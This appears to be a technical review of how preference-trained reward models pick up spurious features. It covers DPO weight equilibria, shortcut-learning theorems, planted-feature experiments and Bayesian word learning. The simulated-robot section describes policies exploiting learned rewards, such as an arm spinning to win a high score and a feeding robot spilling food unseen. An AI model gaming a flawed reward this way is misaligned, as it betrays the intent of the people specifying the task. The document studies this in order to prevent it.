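This does not depend on the small-margin approximation. A linear reward is flexible enough here for Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's guarantee to apply, so with unlimited data it matches the annotators' choice probabilities. If the features vary separately, only one set of weights matches those probabilities. The shift term also vanishes if annotators judge deployment pairs the same way. The strong statement is therefore false when annotators follow Bradley–Terry on features the model can read exactly and the weights are unrestricted. The theorem still holds because "generically" excludes this case.

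### What breaks the equality

The appendices of Moya and colleagues' paper describe several synthetic datasets in which the equality fails for different reasons. In one linear experiment, the labels depend on all the features, including the spurious ones. This contradicts the paper's assumption that spurious features do not affect preferences, so the learner finds a preference that the simulated annotators really have. Another experiment has no annotators. It draws the winner-minus-loser differences directly from a normal distribution with a chosen mean, so m_s can take any value.

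In a small reward-learning experiment with only three comparisons, one intended feature and the spurious feature always change together. Their true weights are 0.1 and 0, but the data determine only the sum, and gradient descent starting from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.05. The identifiability theorems describe this kind of gap in coverage, and Theorem 4.1 excludes it by requiring Σ to be invertible.

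The problem is more general in the neural-network data, where labels follow a hidden quality score by the Bradley–Terry formula. Instead of that score, the network receives a scrambled mixture of features, including ten intended ones that each equal the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. One spurious feature, the shortcut, equals six times the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the noise is independent, averaging the ten intended features estimates the quality with a standard error of about 0.32, while dividing the shortcut by six reduces the error to 0.025. Any learner trained to predict these labels well should therefore rely mainly on the shortcut.

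Something similar could happen in a real reward model, which can measure length exactly but may recognise accuracy only some of the time. Suppose labels depend only on true accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length, and the model's estimate of accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth. If the errors in that estimate are unrelated to length, the estimate gets a weight of 0.71 and length gets 0.21. Length gets weight even with unlimited data and labels as good as Bradley–Terry labels can be, because it helps to predict the part of accuracy that the model misses. A model that recognises accuracy better would rely on length less.

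Bradley–Terry predicts some labeling mistakes, so labels that always favor the better response, as in the post, also depart from the model. Suppose the more accurate response always wins, its accuracy advantage is 1 or 3 with equal chance, and it is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. The equilibrium formula gives weights of 0.30 to accuracy and 0.33 to length, but the implied margins reach 2.4, well outside the range where the formula is reliable.

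Under the exact loss, however, training never converges. A reward based on accuracy alone ranks every pair correctly, so the loss keeps falling as the weight on accuracy grows. The best weight on length approaches ½ log 9, or about 1.1, because length helps with pairs that differ little in accuracy. Length therefore keeps a nonzero weight, as the post says, but its influence relative to accuracy shrinks as training continues.

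This outcome depends on how the features are related. Here the winner's average lead in length is the same whether it leads by 1 or by 3 in accuracy. If the differences instead follow a normal distribution, the expected lead in length is proportional to the lead in accuracy, and the equality m_s = ρ m_c holds even when the labels contain no mistakes.

### Penalties and early stopping

Restrictions on the weights can give length weight even when the labels satisfy the equality. Take annotators who care only about accuracy and a correlation of 0.9, so that m_c = 1 and m_s = 0.9. Without restrictions the weights are (1, 0). Many training methods add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A penalty of strength λ changes the equilibrium equation to

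(Σ + λI) w = μ

where I is the identity matrix and the constant 2/β is again left out. With λ = 0.1, the weights move to (0.725, 0.225). Accuracy and length carry much of the same information in these data, so sharing the weight between them costs little in fit. It also lowers the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.58. More data do not help if the penalty stays the same relative to the average loss.

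A limit on the total size of the weights has the same effect whenever the true weights exceed that limit. Moya and colleagues' experiments on deployment error include both a small penalty and such a limit. DPO's β does not have this effect, because it scales all the weights equally in the equilibrium equation.

Stopping early also leaves weight on length. Start from zero and repeat the update w ← w + 0.1(μ − Σw), without a penalty:

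| Steps | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The weights on accuracy and length rise together at first because the preferred response in most pairs is both more accurate and longer. Few pairs separate the two features, so the correction is 19 times slower than the initial rise.

One of Moya and colleagues' simulations may show this effect. Its annotators judge by the intended features alone, so the spurious weights should end near zero. Those weights rose, then drifted down, and were still above the predicted value after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. Unfinished training is another possible cause, because at the simulation's learning rate of 0.005 and β of 0.5, 15,000 steps equal only about 47 steps in the table if the features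 have the same scale.

### Why networks learn easy features first

A linear model starts with all its features, but a neural network has to construct some of its features during training. Neural networks usually learn simple features before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A network can therefore learn a simple spurious feature before a complex intended one, even if both predict the labels equally well.

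Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. They trained an image classifier and regularly ran it on the birds and the backgrounds separately. For land birds on land, its output for the background settled much sooner than its output for the bird.

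Their theorem gives a condition for this in very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. If the background matches the label in a fraction α of the examples, the network learns it first when

(strength of the background) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the bird)

At α = 0.95, a background 1.2 times as strong as the bird is enough to raise the expected loss on the exceptions above its starting value for some time after training starts. At α = 0.6, the background must be more than five times as strong. The theorem doesn't specify how long the loss stays higher. It also leaves "strength" unknown, so it can't be used to predict which feature of a real dataset a network will learn first.

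*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the training of a small network almost from start to finish. Each input consists of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The correct label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network must learn how they combine. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are random. The labels contain no errors, so the network could classify every example correctly using XOR without the shortcut.

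The network has two layers and trains on fresh examples at every step. Early on, the shortcut's weight in each neuron grows exponentially. The weight on the XOR combination can grow at a similar rate, but its initial boost is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 100. The shortcut soon classifies most examples correctly, so their loss becomes small and they no longer contribute to learning XOR. The examples it gets wrong still have a large loss, but there are too few of them to make up for this.

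LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this continues for as many steps as a similar network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. At that point, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. But the proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem therefore applies only to nearly perfect correlations and doesn't cover, for instance, data in which the share of exceptions stays at 5%.

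When a fixed share λ of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut stops growing once their gradient cancels the gradient from the other examples. At λ = 0.1 this happens at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. More training on fresh data from the same source did help here, because XOR alone could fit every label and the network only needed more time to learn it.

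LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for this case covers only an idealised single neuron. If its XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula gives a catch-up time of about 13 units when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 units at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. These times don't predict how long a whole network would take. In a simulation of a ten-neuron network with 10% exceptions, the shortcut dominated and the XOR weights stayed small.

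Both theorems concern classifiers that label one input at a time. Reward models apply the same logistic loss to the difference between two scores, so features plausibly compete in a similar way. Length is easy for a network to detect, while the accuracy of a response can depend on how its parts fit together, such as whether a cited fact supports the sentence before it. But neither paper proves its result for preference pairs, and a reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with many complex features of the kind the small XOR network had to learn from scratch.

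## Experiments that plant a misleading feature

To test the theory that correlated features gain weight, researchers can define the true reward themselves. They train a model on labels from that reward, using data in which a spurious feature correlates with it, then test the model on data where they have removed or reversed the correlation. If the model relies only on the intended feature, its accuracy will stay the same. If it relies only on the spurious feature, its accuracy will fall to about 50% when the correlation is removed and towards 0% when a strong correlation is reversed.

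### Simulated robots

The 2022 study by Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. A robot had to feed a patient (the robot that learned to move its spoon behind the patient's head), a jointed arm had to reach a target, and a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded runs in which it acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They then used the true reward to label every possible pair of runs. The 52,326 pairs in the largest dataset come from only 324 runs, so the reward model was trained on much less behaviour than the number of pairs suggests.

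| Task | Accuracy on test pairs (52,326 training pairs) | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

More data helped a lot on the feeding task but hardly at all on the other two. In the reaching task, the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. The learned reward was 45.0 for this behaviour and 3.4 for the expert's, while the true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. Yet the same reward model correctly ranked an ordinary run with a folded arm below a run that reached the target.

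A simulated running robot was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. With 780 pairs, the learned reward still scored the worse policy above the expert, but with 52,326 pairs it scored the expert far higher. The policy trained on this second reward still performed badly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to a failure of the reinforcement learning.

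### Why optimisation leaves the training data

The arm spun because of a very small error in the reward model. In the recorded runs, faster rotation was weakly correlated with higher reward, and the model gave it a slightly positive weight. Suppose the learned reward is −distance + 0.05 × speed, and that in the training runs distance ranges from 0 to 2 and speed from 0 to 4. Speed then changes the score by at most 0.2, so the model ranks nearly every pair correctly. But an arm spinning at speed 100 at a distance of 2 from the target scores −2 + 5 = 3, while an arm resting on the target scores 0.

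Test accuracy is an average over recorded behaviour, but reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that scores highest, so it moves towards any behaviour the reward model scores too high. The largest errors tend to be in places the training runs never reached, because no label corrected them there. Theorem 5.3 of Moya and colleagues assumes the deployment data is given, but here the policy produces that data, and training pushes the policy towards the reward model's mistakes.

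Tien and colleagues estimated the size of this shift by training a classifier to tell recorded behaviour from the new policy's behaviour. They then tried subtracting the estimated shift from the reward. The policies got worse, apparently because they could now exploit errors in the classifier too. (The KL penalty used for language models does not have this particular weakness, since it compares the probabilities of two known models.)

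They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. They took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled all the new pairs, continued training both the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. These comparisons should have shown the reward model exactly the behaviour it was overrating, so it is unclear why they did not help more.

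### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing information

In most of these experiments, the misleading feature was already present in the robot's sensor readings or in the way the expert moved, rather than planted by the researchers. They could still test cause and effect by removing inputs. The true reward for reaching depends only on the fingertip's position relative to the target and on the force the motors use, but the reward model also received joint angles and rotation speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to how many remained. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the model had misused an input that matters to the true reward, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

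When simulated users chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their labels were noisy, but fewer than 3% were wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, yet the resulting policies were far worse. Increasing the number of noisy pairs seemed to make the policies worse still, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. The effect was similar when simulated users skipped any pair in which both runs were poor.

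The identifiability theorems, in which Bradley–Terry noise is useful, don't cover this case, because 324 runs are only a small fraction of all possible trajectories. Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores harmless changes such as rescaling. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the recorded behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

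Hiding relevant information was worse. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the table, probably because this test used a larger reward network. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

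Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with perfect labels, all the relevant inputs, no irrelevant ones, more data and a larger network. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had enough information to work this out, but it learned simpler patterns. When the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened, performance rose sharply. This fits the theory that networks learn simple features before complex ones, although the experiment did not track the order in which the network learned them.

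### Recorded data with few failures

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds, each with a misleading feature, to study preference learning in which people compare only behaviour recorded in advance. In three of the worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. A good run goes straight to the goal and stops there, so still water accompanies success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the misleading feature is the position of the goal or the colour of a key, which follows the usual pattern in about 90% of training environments.

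Chen and colleagues also limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data, since real-world failures are often too costly to collect. This limit makes the problem harder because runs that stop in the wrong place are the kind of example that distinguishes still water from the goal.

Even with the same method and kind of data, some training runs found the intended goal and others rewarded the misleading feature. In one test, ordinary reward learning failed in 6 of 25 runs. In a grid with a row of lava to cross, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The proposed method, which chooses which recorded trajectories to compare and sorts them into a ranking, failed in 2 of 25 runs, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

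The standard number of comparisons for the simpler tasks was 300. Ordinary training still failed in some runs with 900, and its results became as consistent as the new method's only with 1,500.

### Language models choosing hotels

Moya and colleagues applied the same design to language models. They wrote descriptions of pairs of hotels and computed each hotel's true value from its price, distance, star rating and the amenities a particular traveller needed. Each description also included seven attributes with no effect on that value: street number, floor number, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In the training data, better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and so on, with a correlation strength of 0.99. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with DPO on 5,000 pairs.

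The model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs like those in training. Accuracy fell to 74% when the seven irrelevant attributes were unrelated to value, and to 64% when better hotels were worse on those attributes. The labels still depended only on the true values, so the change in the irrelevant attributes caused the drop. A model that relied on them alone would have scored close to zero in the reversed test. This model scored 64%, so it had learned to use both kinds of attribute, and the relevant ones usually determined its choice.

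Many travellers would reasonably prefer some of the planted attributes, such as a recent renovation or a premium chain. The model may have learned that preference during pretraining, so the fall may not reflect only what it learned from the 5,000 comparisons. The model also favoured the second option. In the reversed test, its accuracy was 73% for the second hotel and 56% for the first.

In a follow-up, Moya and colleagues planted a feature in more natural text. They took pairs of safe and unsafe responses from an existing dataset, always labelled the safe one as preferred, and inserted an emoji a different number of times in each response. Safe responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Even after the researchers added 500 randomly chosen ties to discourage reliance on emojis, accuracy on this test was only 59%.

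*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes an experiment in which the misleading feature fits every training example. The model must pick the odd one out of five foods. When four of the five are always fruits, "choose the odd one out" and "choose the one that isn't a fruit" both give the right answer every time. On other categories, a reward model trained this way often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The second rule would produce roughly that score, but a model that had learned nothing transferable would score the same.

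### Different training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training on contaminated data. Besides DPO, the researchers tested supervised fine-tuning, which imitates demonstrations, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. They used three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and planted nine patterns, each in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy at the two levels, averaged over the three models.

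| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
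| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document: the preferred answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: correct responses use only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

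In the other two instruction tasks, accuracy was close to zero for supervised fine-tuning and KTO and at most 13% for DPO, so we can learn little about the planted patterns from these tasks.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in maths and that supervised fine-tuning does better on questions about documents. The scores do differ in this way, but they already differ at 10% contamination. If a method resists a planted pattern, its scores should change little between 10% and 90% contamination. DPO's scores changed little on every task, while supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points on one document task and 12 on another, and gained 10 on one of the maths tasks.

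This still doesn't show that DPO resists misleading features. DPO made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three at nearly seven times the learning rate. DPO's accuracy on the document questions was between 28% and 31% in all eight conditions, as one would expect if the training had barely changed the model. The tests also used broader data rather than data with the pattern reversed, so a model could have learned to rely on dates or common words without losing accuracy. The largest fall has a simpler explanation than a spurious feature, since a model that mostly sees "no answer" as the response to imitate will learn to give it.

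### Does more data help?

Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on data in which a shortcut predicted the labels better than the intended features did. As the theory predicts, more data did not help. When the shortcut's correlation with the labels was reversed, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

In the grid worlds and the feeding task, by contrast, more data helped, which is also consistent with the theory. In the grid worlds, the model had access to the relevant features, and larger samples contained more exceptions. The larger feeding datasets came from more runs, which gave the reward model more varied behaviour to learn from.

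The hotel results are harder to interpret because the model's reliance on irrelevant attributes could be a sign of unfinished training. The relevant attributes appear in plain text and the labels contain no errors, so the model could in principle have learned to ignore the rest, but it made only one pass through 5,000 pairs. In the two-feature model from the theory, a correlation of 0.99 makes the correction 199 times slower than the initial rise in both weights. The results don't show whether the reliance would persist in a much longer run.

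One of Moya and colleagues' linear experiments is harder to explain. Its labels depended only on the intended features, and the spurious features had a correlation of 0.75 with them. When the researchers reversed this correlation, accuracy levelled off just below 50%, even with 50,000 pairs. That should not happen if all the features had the same scale. Even the first training step would give the spurious features only 0.75 times the weight of the intended ones, so 1 − 0.75² = 0.44 of the intended signal would remain after the reversal, enough to keep accuracy above 50%. Spurious features with a larger scale, combined with the experiment's limit on the total size of the weights, could explain the result.

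### How many exceptions are enough

Experimenters choose how strong a planted correlation is, and natural preference data may contain none that strong. A correlation of 0.99 across seven attributes at once is a severe test, and a model that fails it might do much better on data where length and quality are only weakly correlated.

The clearest evidence on how much training data must vary to keep agents from relying on a misleading feature comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and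 colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so the mistake was in what the policy learned, not in a reward model. The 2% figure may also fail to carry over to preference data because preference datasets can be much smaller. An agent that plays a very large number of levels meets many exceptions even when they are rare, and the correct reward registers each missed coin. A set of 300 comparisons with 2% exceptions contains only six of them.

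## Studies of people and models that learn from a handful of examples

A reward model may need many counterexamples before it stops relying on a misleading feature, but people often learn a new word from one or two examples. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a dog could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things or the front half of a dog, yet usually guesses about right. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposes that the child considers only a few of the possible meanings and treats the examples as a sample of the things the word covers.

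### The size principle

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people learn from a few examples with a number game. A hidden rule covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few that fit, such as 60, 80, 10 and 30. "Multiples of ten" and "even numbers" both fit all four, but "multiples of ten" seems the far better guess. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence that every example ended in zero.

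Bayes' rule turns this intuition into a number. The probability of a concept h after seeing examples X is proportional to P(h) × P(X | h), where P(h) is the prior, the concept's plausibility before any examples. If the examples come at random from the concept, then

P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)^n

for n examples that all fit, and zero if any example does not. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. There are ten multiples of ten and 50 even numbers up to 100, so each example is five times as likely under the narrower rule. After one example the odds are 5 to 1, and after four they are 5⁴, or 625 to 1, if both rules started with equal priors.

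The size principle alone can't identify the intended concept. The rule "10, 30, 60 and 80 only" makes the examples 39 times as likely as "multiples of ten" does, because it covers four numbers instead of ten. A learner avoids choosing that rule only by giving such arbitrary lists a very low prior. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always settle on the examples themselves and never generalise.

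Their main experiment tested the principle on 22 students. The students saw one or three pictures labelled with an invented word such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. The percentages below are averages across animals, vegetables and vehicles, and dogs are the example for all three.

| Examples of a "fep" | Chose other Dalmatians | Chose other dogs | Chose other animals |
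|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Three different animals | 94% | 91% | 87% |

The share of students who extended the word to other dogs fell from 76% after one Dalmatian to 16% after three, even though the two extra examples ruled nothing out, since any meaning that covers one Dalmatian covers three. If we read these percentages as probabilities, the odds of the wider meaning fell by a factor of about 17, or roughly four per extra example. There are many more than four dogs for each Dalmatian, so the students narrowed the meaning less than the ratio of dogs to Dalmatians would justify. Xu and Tenenbaum's model fits these choices well, but they built its set of candidate meanings from similarity ratings by the same students, who were told to base their ratings on whatever had mattered to them in the word task. The good fit is therefore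 weaker evidence than the drop in the students' percentages.

A learner that tracks only correlations between features and labels has no basis for narrowing the meaning of "fep" from dogs to Dalmatians. Whether it has seen one Dalmatian labeled "fep" or three, the word has occurred with Dalmatian features 100% of the time and with dog features 100% of the time. Reward models share this limitation because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the probability of the label given the pair, but not on the probability of the pair itself. The loss therefore has no term for suspicious coincidences, such as every example of a dog being a Dalmatian.

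All Dalmatians are dogs, but accurate responses and long responses are overlapping categories, and neither contains the other. Xu and Tenenbaum apply the same reasoning to an earlier experiment with overlapping categories. People saw an object with an odd shape, made of an unfamiliar material, and had to decide whether a new word named the kind of object or the material. They tended to choose the material after seeing one object but the kind of object after seeing several identical ones, even though shape and material had again appeared with the word equally often. There are more distinct shapes than materials, so a repeated odd shape is a bigger coincidence than a repeated material.

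### When the examples do not come from the concept

The ratio of 625 to 1 depends on how the four numbers were chosen. If the player picked them and was told that each one fits, four confirmations are certain under both rules, so the ratio stays at 1 to 1.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with adults and preschool children in a separate study. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each a fep. In the other, the experimenter labelled one object and asked the learner to find two more, and children who got both right received a sticker. Learners made the safe choice and picked objects that looked like the first. Both groups then had essentially the same three labelled examples, but learners whose teacher had picked all three restricted the word to that narrow type, while the others extended it more widely. Another experiment found that four-year-olds narrowed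 a word's meaning after hearing it applied to three similar objects, but not after hearing it three times for one object, which is only one independent sample.

A learner may not know where the examples came from. Suppose the player of the number game thinks it equally likely that the four numbers came from the concept or from the whole range of 1 to 100. The odds for "multiples of ten" drop only from 625 to about 588, because four random numbers would hardly ever all end in zero. But if the alternative source produces only multiples of ten, the odds drop to 2. Doubt about the source matters most when the alternative source would have produced the same coincidence anyway. A language model that nearly always writes long answers is such a source, so the length of its examples is little evidence that anyone wants long answers.

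### Teaching by showing

Teachers usually do better than pick at random. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare two sets of examples of even numbers: 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. If the even numbers run up to 202, a random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either. But a learner choosing between "even numbers" and "the number 2" would favour the second by about a million to one after the first set, and would rule it out after the second set. In their model, a teacher therefore picks examples d for a concept h with probability proportional to

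P(learner infers h | d)^α

where a larger α means a teacher who tries harder to choose the best examples.

One study tested whether people demonstrating a task choose actions that make their goal clearer. In its first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner which goal was the right one. For two of the goals, one route was more revealing because it looked less like a route to another goal. People showing a partner the goal took that route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

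The second experiment, with another 60 people, is closer to reward learning. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who only wanted points took the shortest route, so it was often unclear whether they had avoided a colour or just had no need to cross it. People who were teaching earned just as many points, but they crossed several safe colours and looped back over them, revisiting a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

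Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm still recovered the true rewards better from the teaching routes. Well-chosen examples can therefore help even when the learning algorithm doesn't account for how they were chosen.

A learner can draw stronger conclusions from an example if it assumes that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that must work out whether it may walk on the grass. A person who is simply walking takes the grass half the time if it is allowed and always keeps to the pavement if it is not. A teacher always takes the grass if it is allowed, to show that it is. Suppose the person takes the pavement. With even prior odds, a robot that assumes ordinary walking puts the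 chance of a ban at two thirds, while one that assumes teaching is certain of it. If the grass is allowed and the person simply preferred the pavement that day, the second robot is certain of a ban that does not exist.

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds for any task in which person and robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairings are:

1. a teacher and a robot that assumes teaching
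2. a teacher and a literal robot
3. a non-teacher and a literal robot
4. a non-teacher and a robot that assumes teaching

In the proof, the top and bottom gaps hold because a robot with the right model of the person does at least as well as one with the wrong model. The middle gap holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does.

They conclude that it is safer to assume the person is literal, meaning not deliberately teaching. The theorem supports this only in part, because it compares results across different people, and a teacher supplies better examples. It does not compare how much each wrong assumption lowers the payoff. Suppose that with a teacher, the payoff is 100 if the learner assumes a teacher and 80 if it assumes a non-teacher, and that with a non-teacher, the payoff is 79 if the learner assumes a non-teacher and 78 if it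 assumes a teacher. Wrongly assuming a non-teacher would then lower the payoff by 20, and wrongly assuming a teacher would lower it by 1.

Their analysis of human data is stronger evidence. On the coloured-tile routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the robot that assumed teaching, even when people were trying to teach. The difference was not statistically significant, but the assumption should have produced a clear gain, as it did in simulations. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The mixture therefore explains about ten points of the shortfall, and the rest is unexplained.

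A model that predicts people's actions more accurately may not be better at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan give a small example with two possible goals, in which one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does but infers the goals less well. In the example, the same goal is behind one ambiguous action in two cases out of three. The better predictor rates both goals equally likely after that action, while the worse one favours the goal that is more often behind it.

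### What preference pairs and demonstrations allow a learner to assume

In ordinary preference data, a language model writes both responses and the annotator only picks one. The pair is equally likely to appear whatever the annotator wants, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and only the label gives evidence of their intent. This matches the condition in which the children chose the objects themselves.

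No one chooses these pairs to teach, either, and the annotator had no pair of equally long responses to pick. A learner that assumed a teacher had chosen them might mistake the difference in length for a deliberate one, because a teacher who cared only about accuracy would have picked responses of equal length.

The assumption is more reasonable when a person writes both responses, or edits one to produce the other and changes only what matters. Even then, most of the benefit comes from the pair itself. Take two candidate rewards, one that gives a point for accuracy and one that gives a point for length, and suppose the accurate response wins all ten of ten comparisons:

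| Accurate response is | Odds for accuracy over length after one label | After ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| longer | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| the same length | 1.46 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| shorter | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

These odds use the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which doesn't assume that the examples were chosen to teach. In a matched pair, where both responses are the same length, the length reward gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so a prediction based on it can still be right by luck. In an opposed pair, where the preferred response is shorter, the length reward favors the wrong one.

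Demonstrations are different because the person produces the response, so it comes from the set of responses they would accept. Training by imitation already applies a version of the size principle. A model's probabilities over all responses sum to one, so a model that spreads them evenly over a thousand responses gives each demonstration a probability of one in a thousand. A model that spreads them evenly over fewer responses, still including the demonstrations, gives each demonstration a higher probability and therefore fits better.

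The size principle makes demonstrations informative, but it also gives weight to their accidental features. Suppose a person who wants accurate answers happens to write short ones, and half of all accurate answers are short. Each demonstration then doubles the odds of "accurate and short" relative to "accurate", so five demonstrations raise them by a factor of 32. The repeated brevity is legitimate evidence, but the size principle can't distinguish a preference for short answers from a habit of writing them. Only a prior, an instruction or a demonstration with a long answer would settle that.

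### Language models given ambiguous examples

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon". The correct label, X or Y, might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor location. The test used six features, grouped into three such pairs. People and models labelled 20 sentences and saw the right answer after each one.

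The first sentence shows a perfect learner which letter would go with each feature, but not which feature matters. If the two features vary independently, each later sentence has an even chance of separating them, so the probability that the task is still ambiguous after k sentences is (1/2)^(k−1). That is one in eight after four sentences and about one in 500,000 after twenty. If the features agreed in 95% of sentences, the task would still be ambiguous after twenty sentences 38% of the time.

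The models and the people all fell well short of this ideal. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people. Tamkin and colleagues warn that fatigue may have held people back, and each person saw only one sequence, with no chance to get used to the format. The plain davinci model, which is about the same size as text-davinci-002 but had no training on human feedback, did much worse than it.

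People also brought their own biases. In a separate test, they saw two ambiguous labelled sentences and an instruction that withheld the relevant feature. Most accuracy scores were near 50%, as expected from guessing, but people scored 100% when the feature was negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may stand out to people as something a task would be about. Those participants answered correctly because their prior happened to match the experimenters' choice.

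Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, each containing 4 to 20 labelled sentences. On the other two tasks, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to beat it over the first eight sentences. Training on the same kinds of sentences with only one feature varying in each prompt gave no improvement, so the gain came from the ambiguity of the training prompts. The test could distinguish the intended feature from the competing one because the two no longer varied together in later sentences. But the new tasks had the same format as the old ones. The model may have learned to choose between two features of a short sentence, which is much easier than finding the right feature of a long answer.

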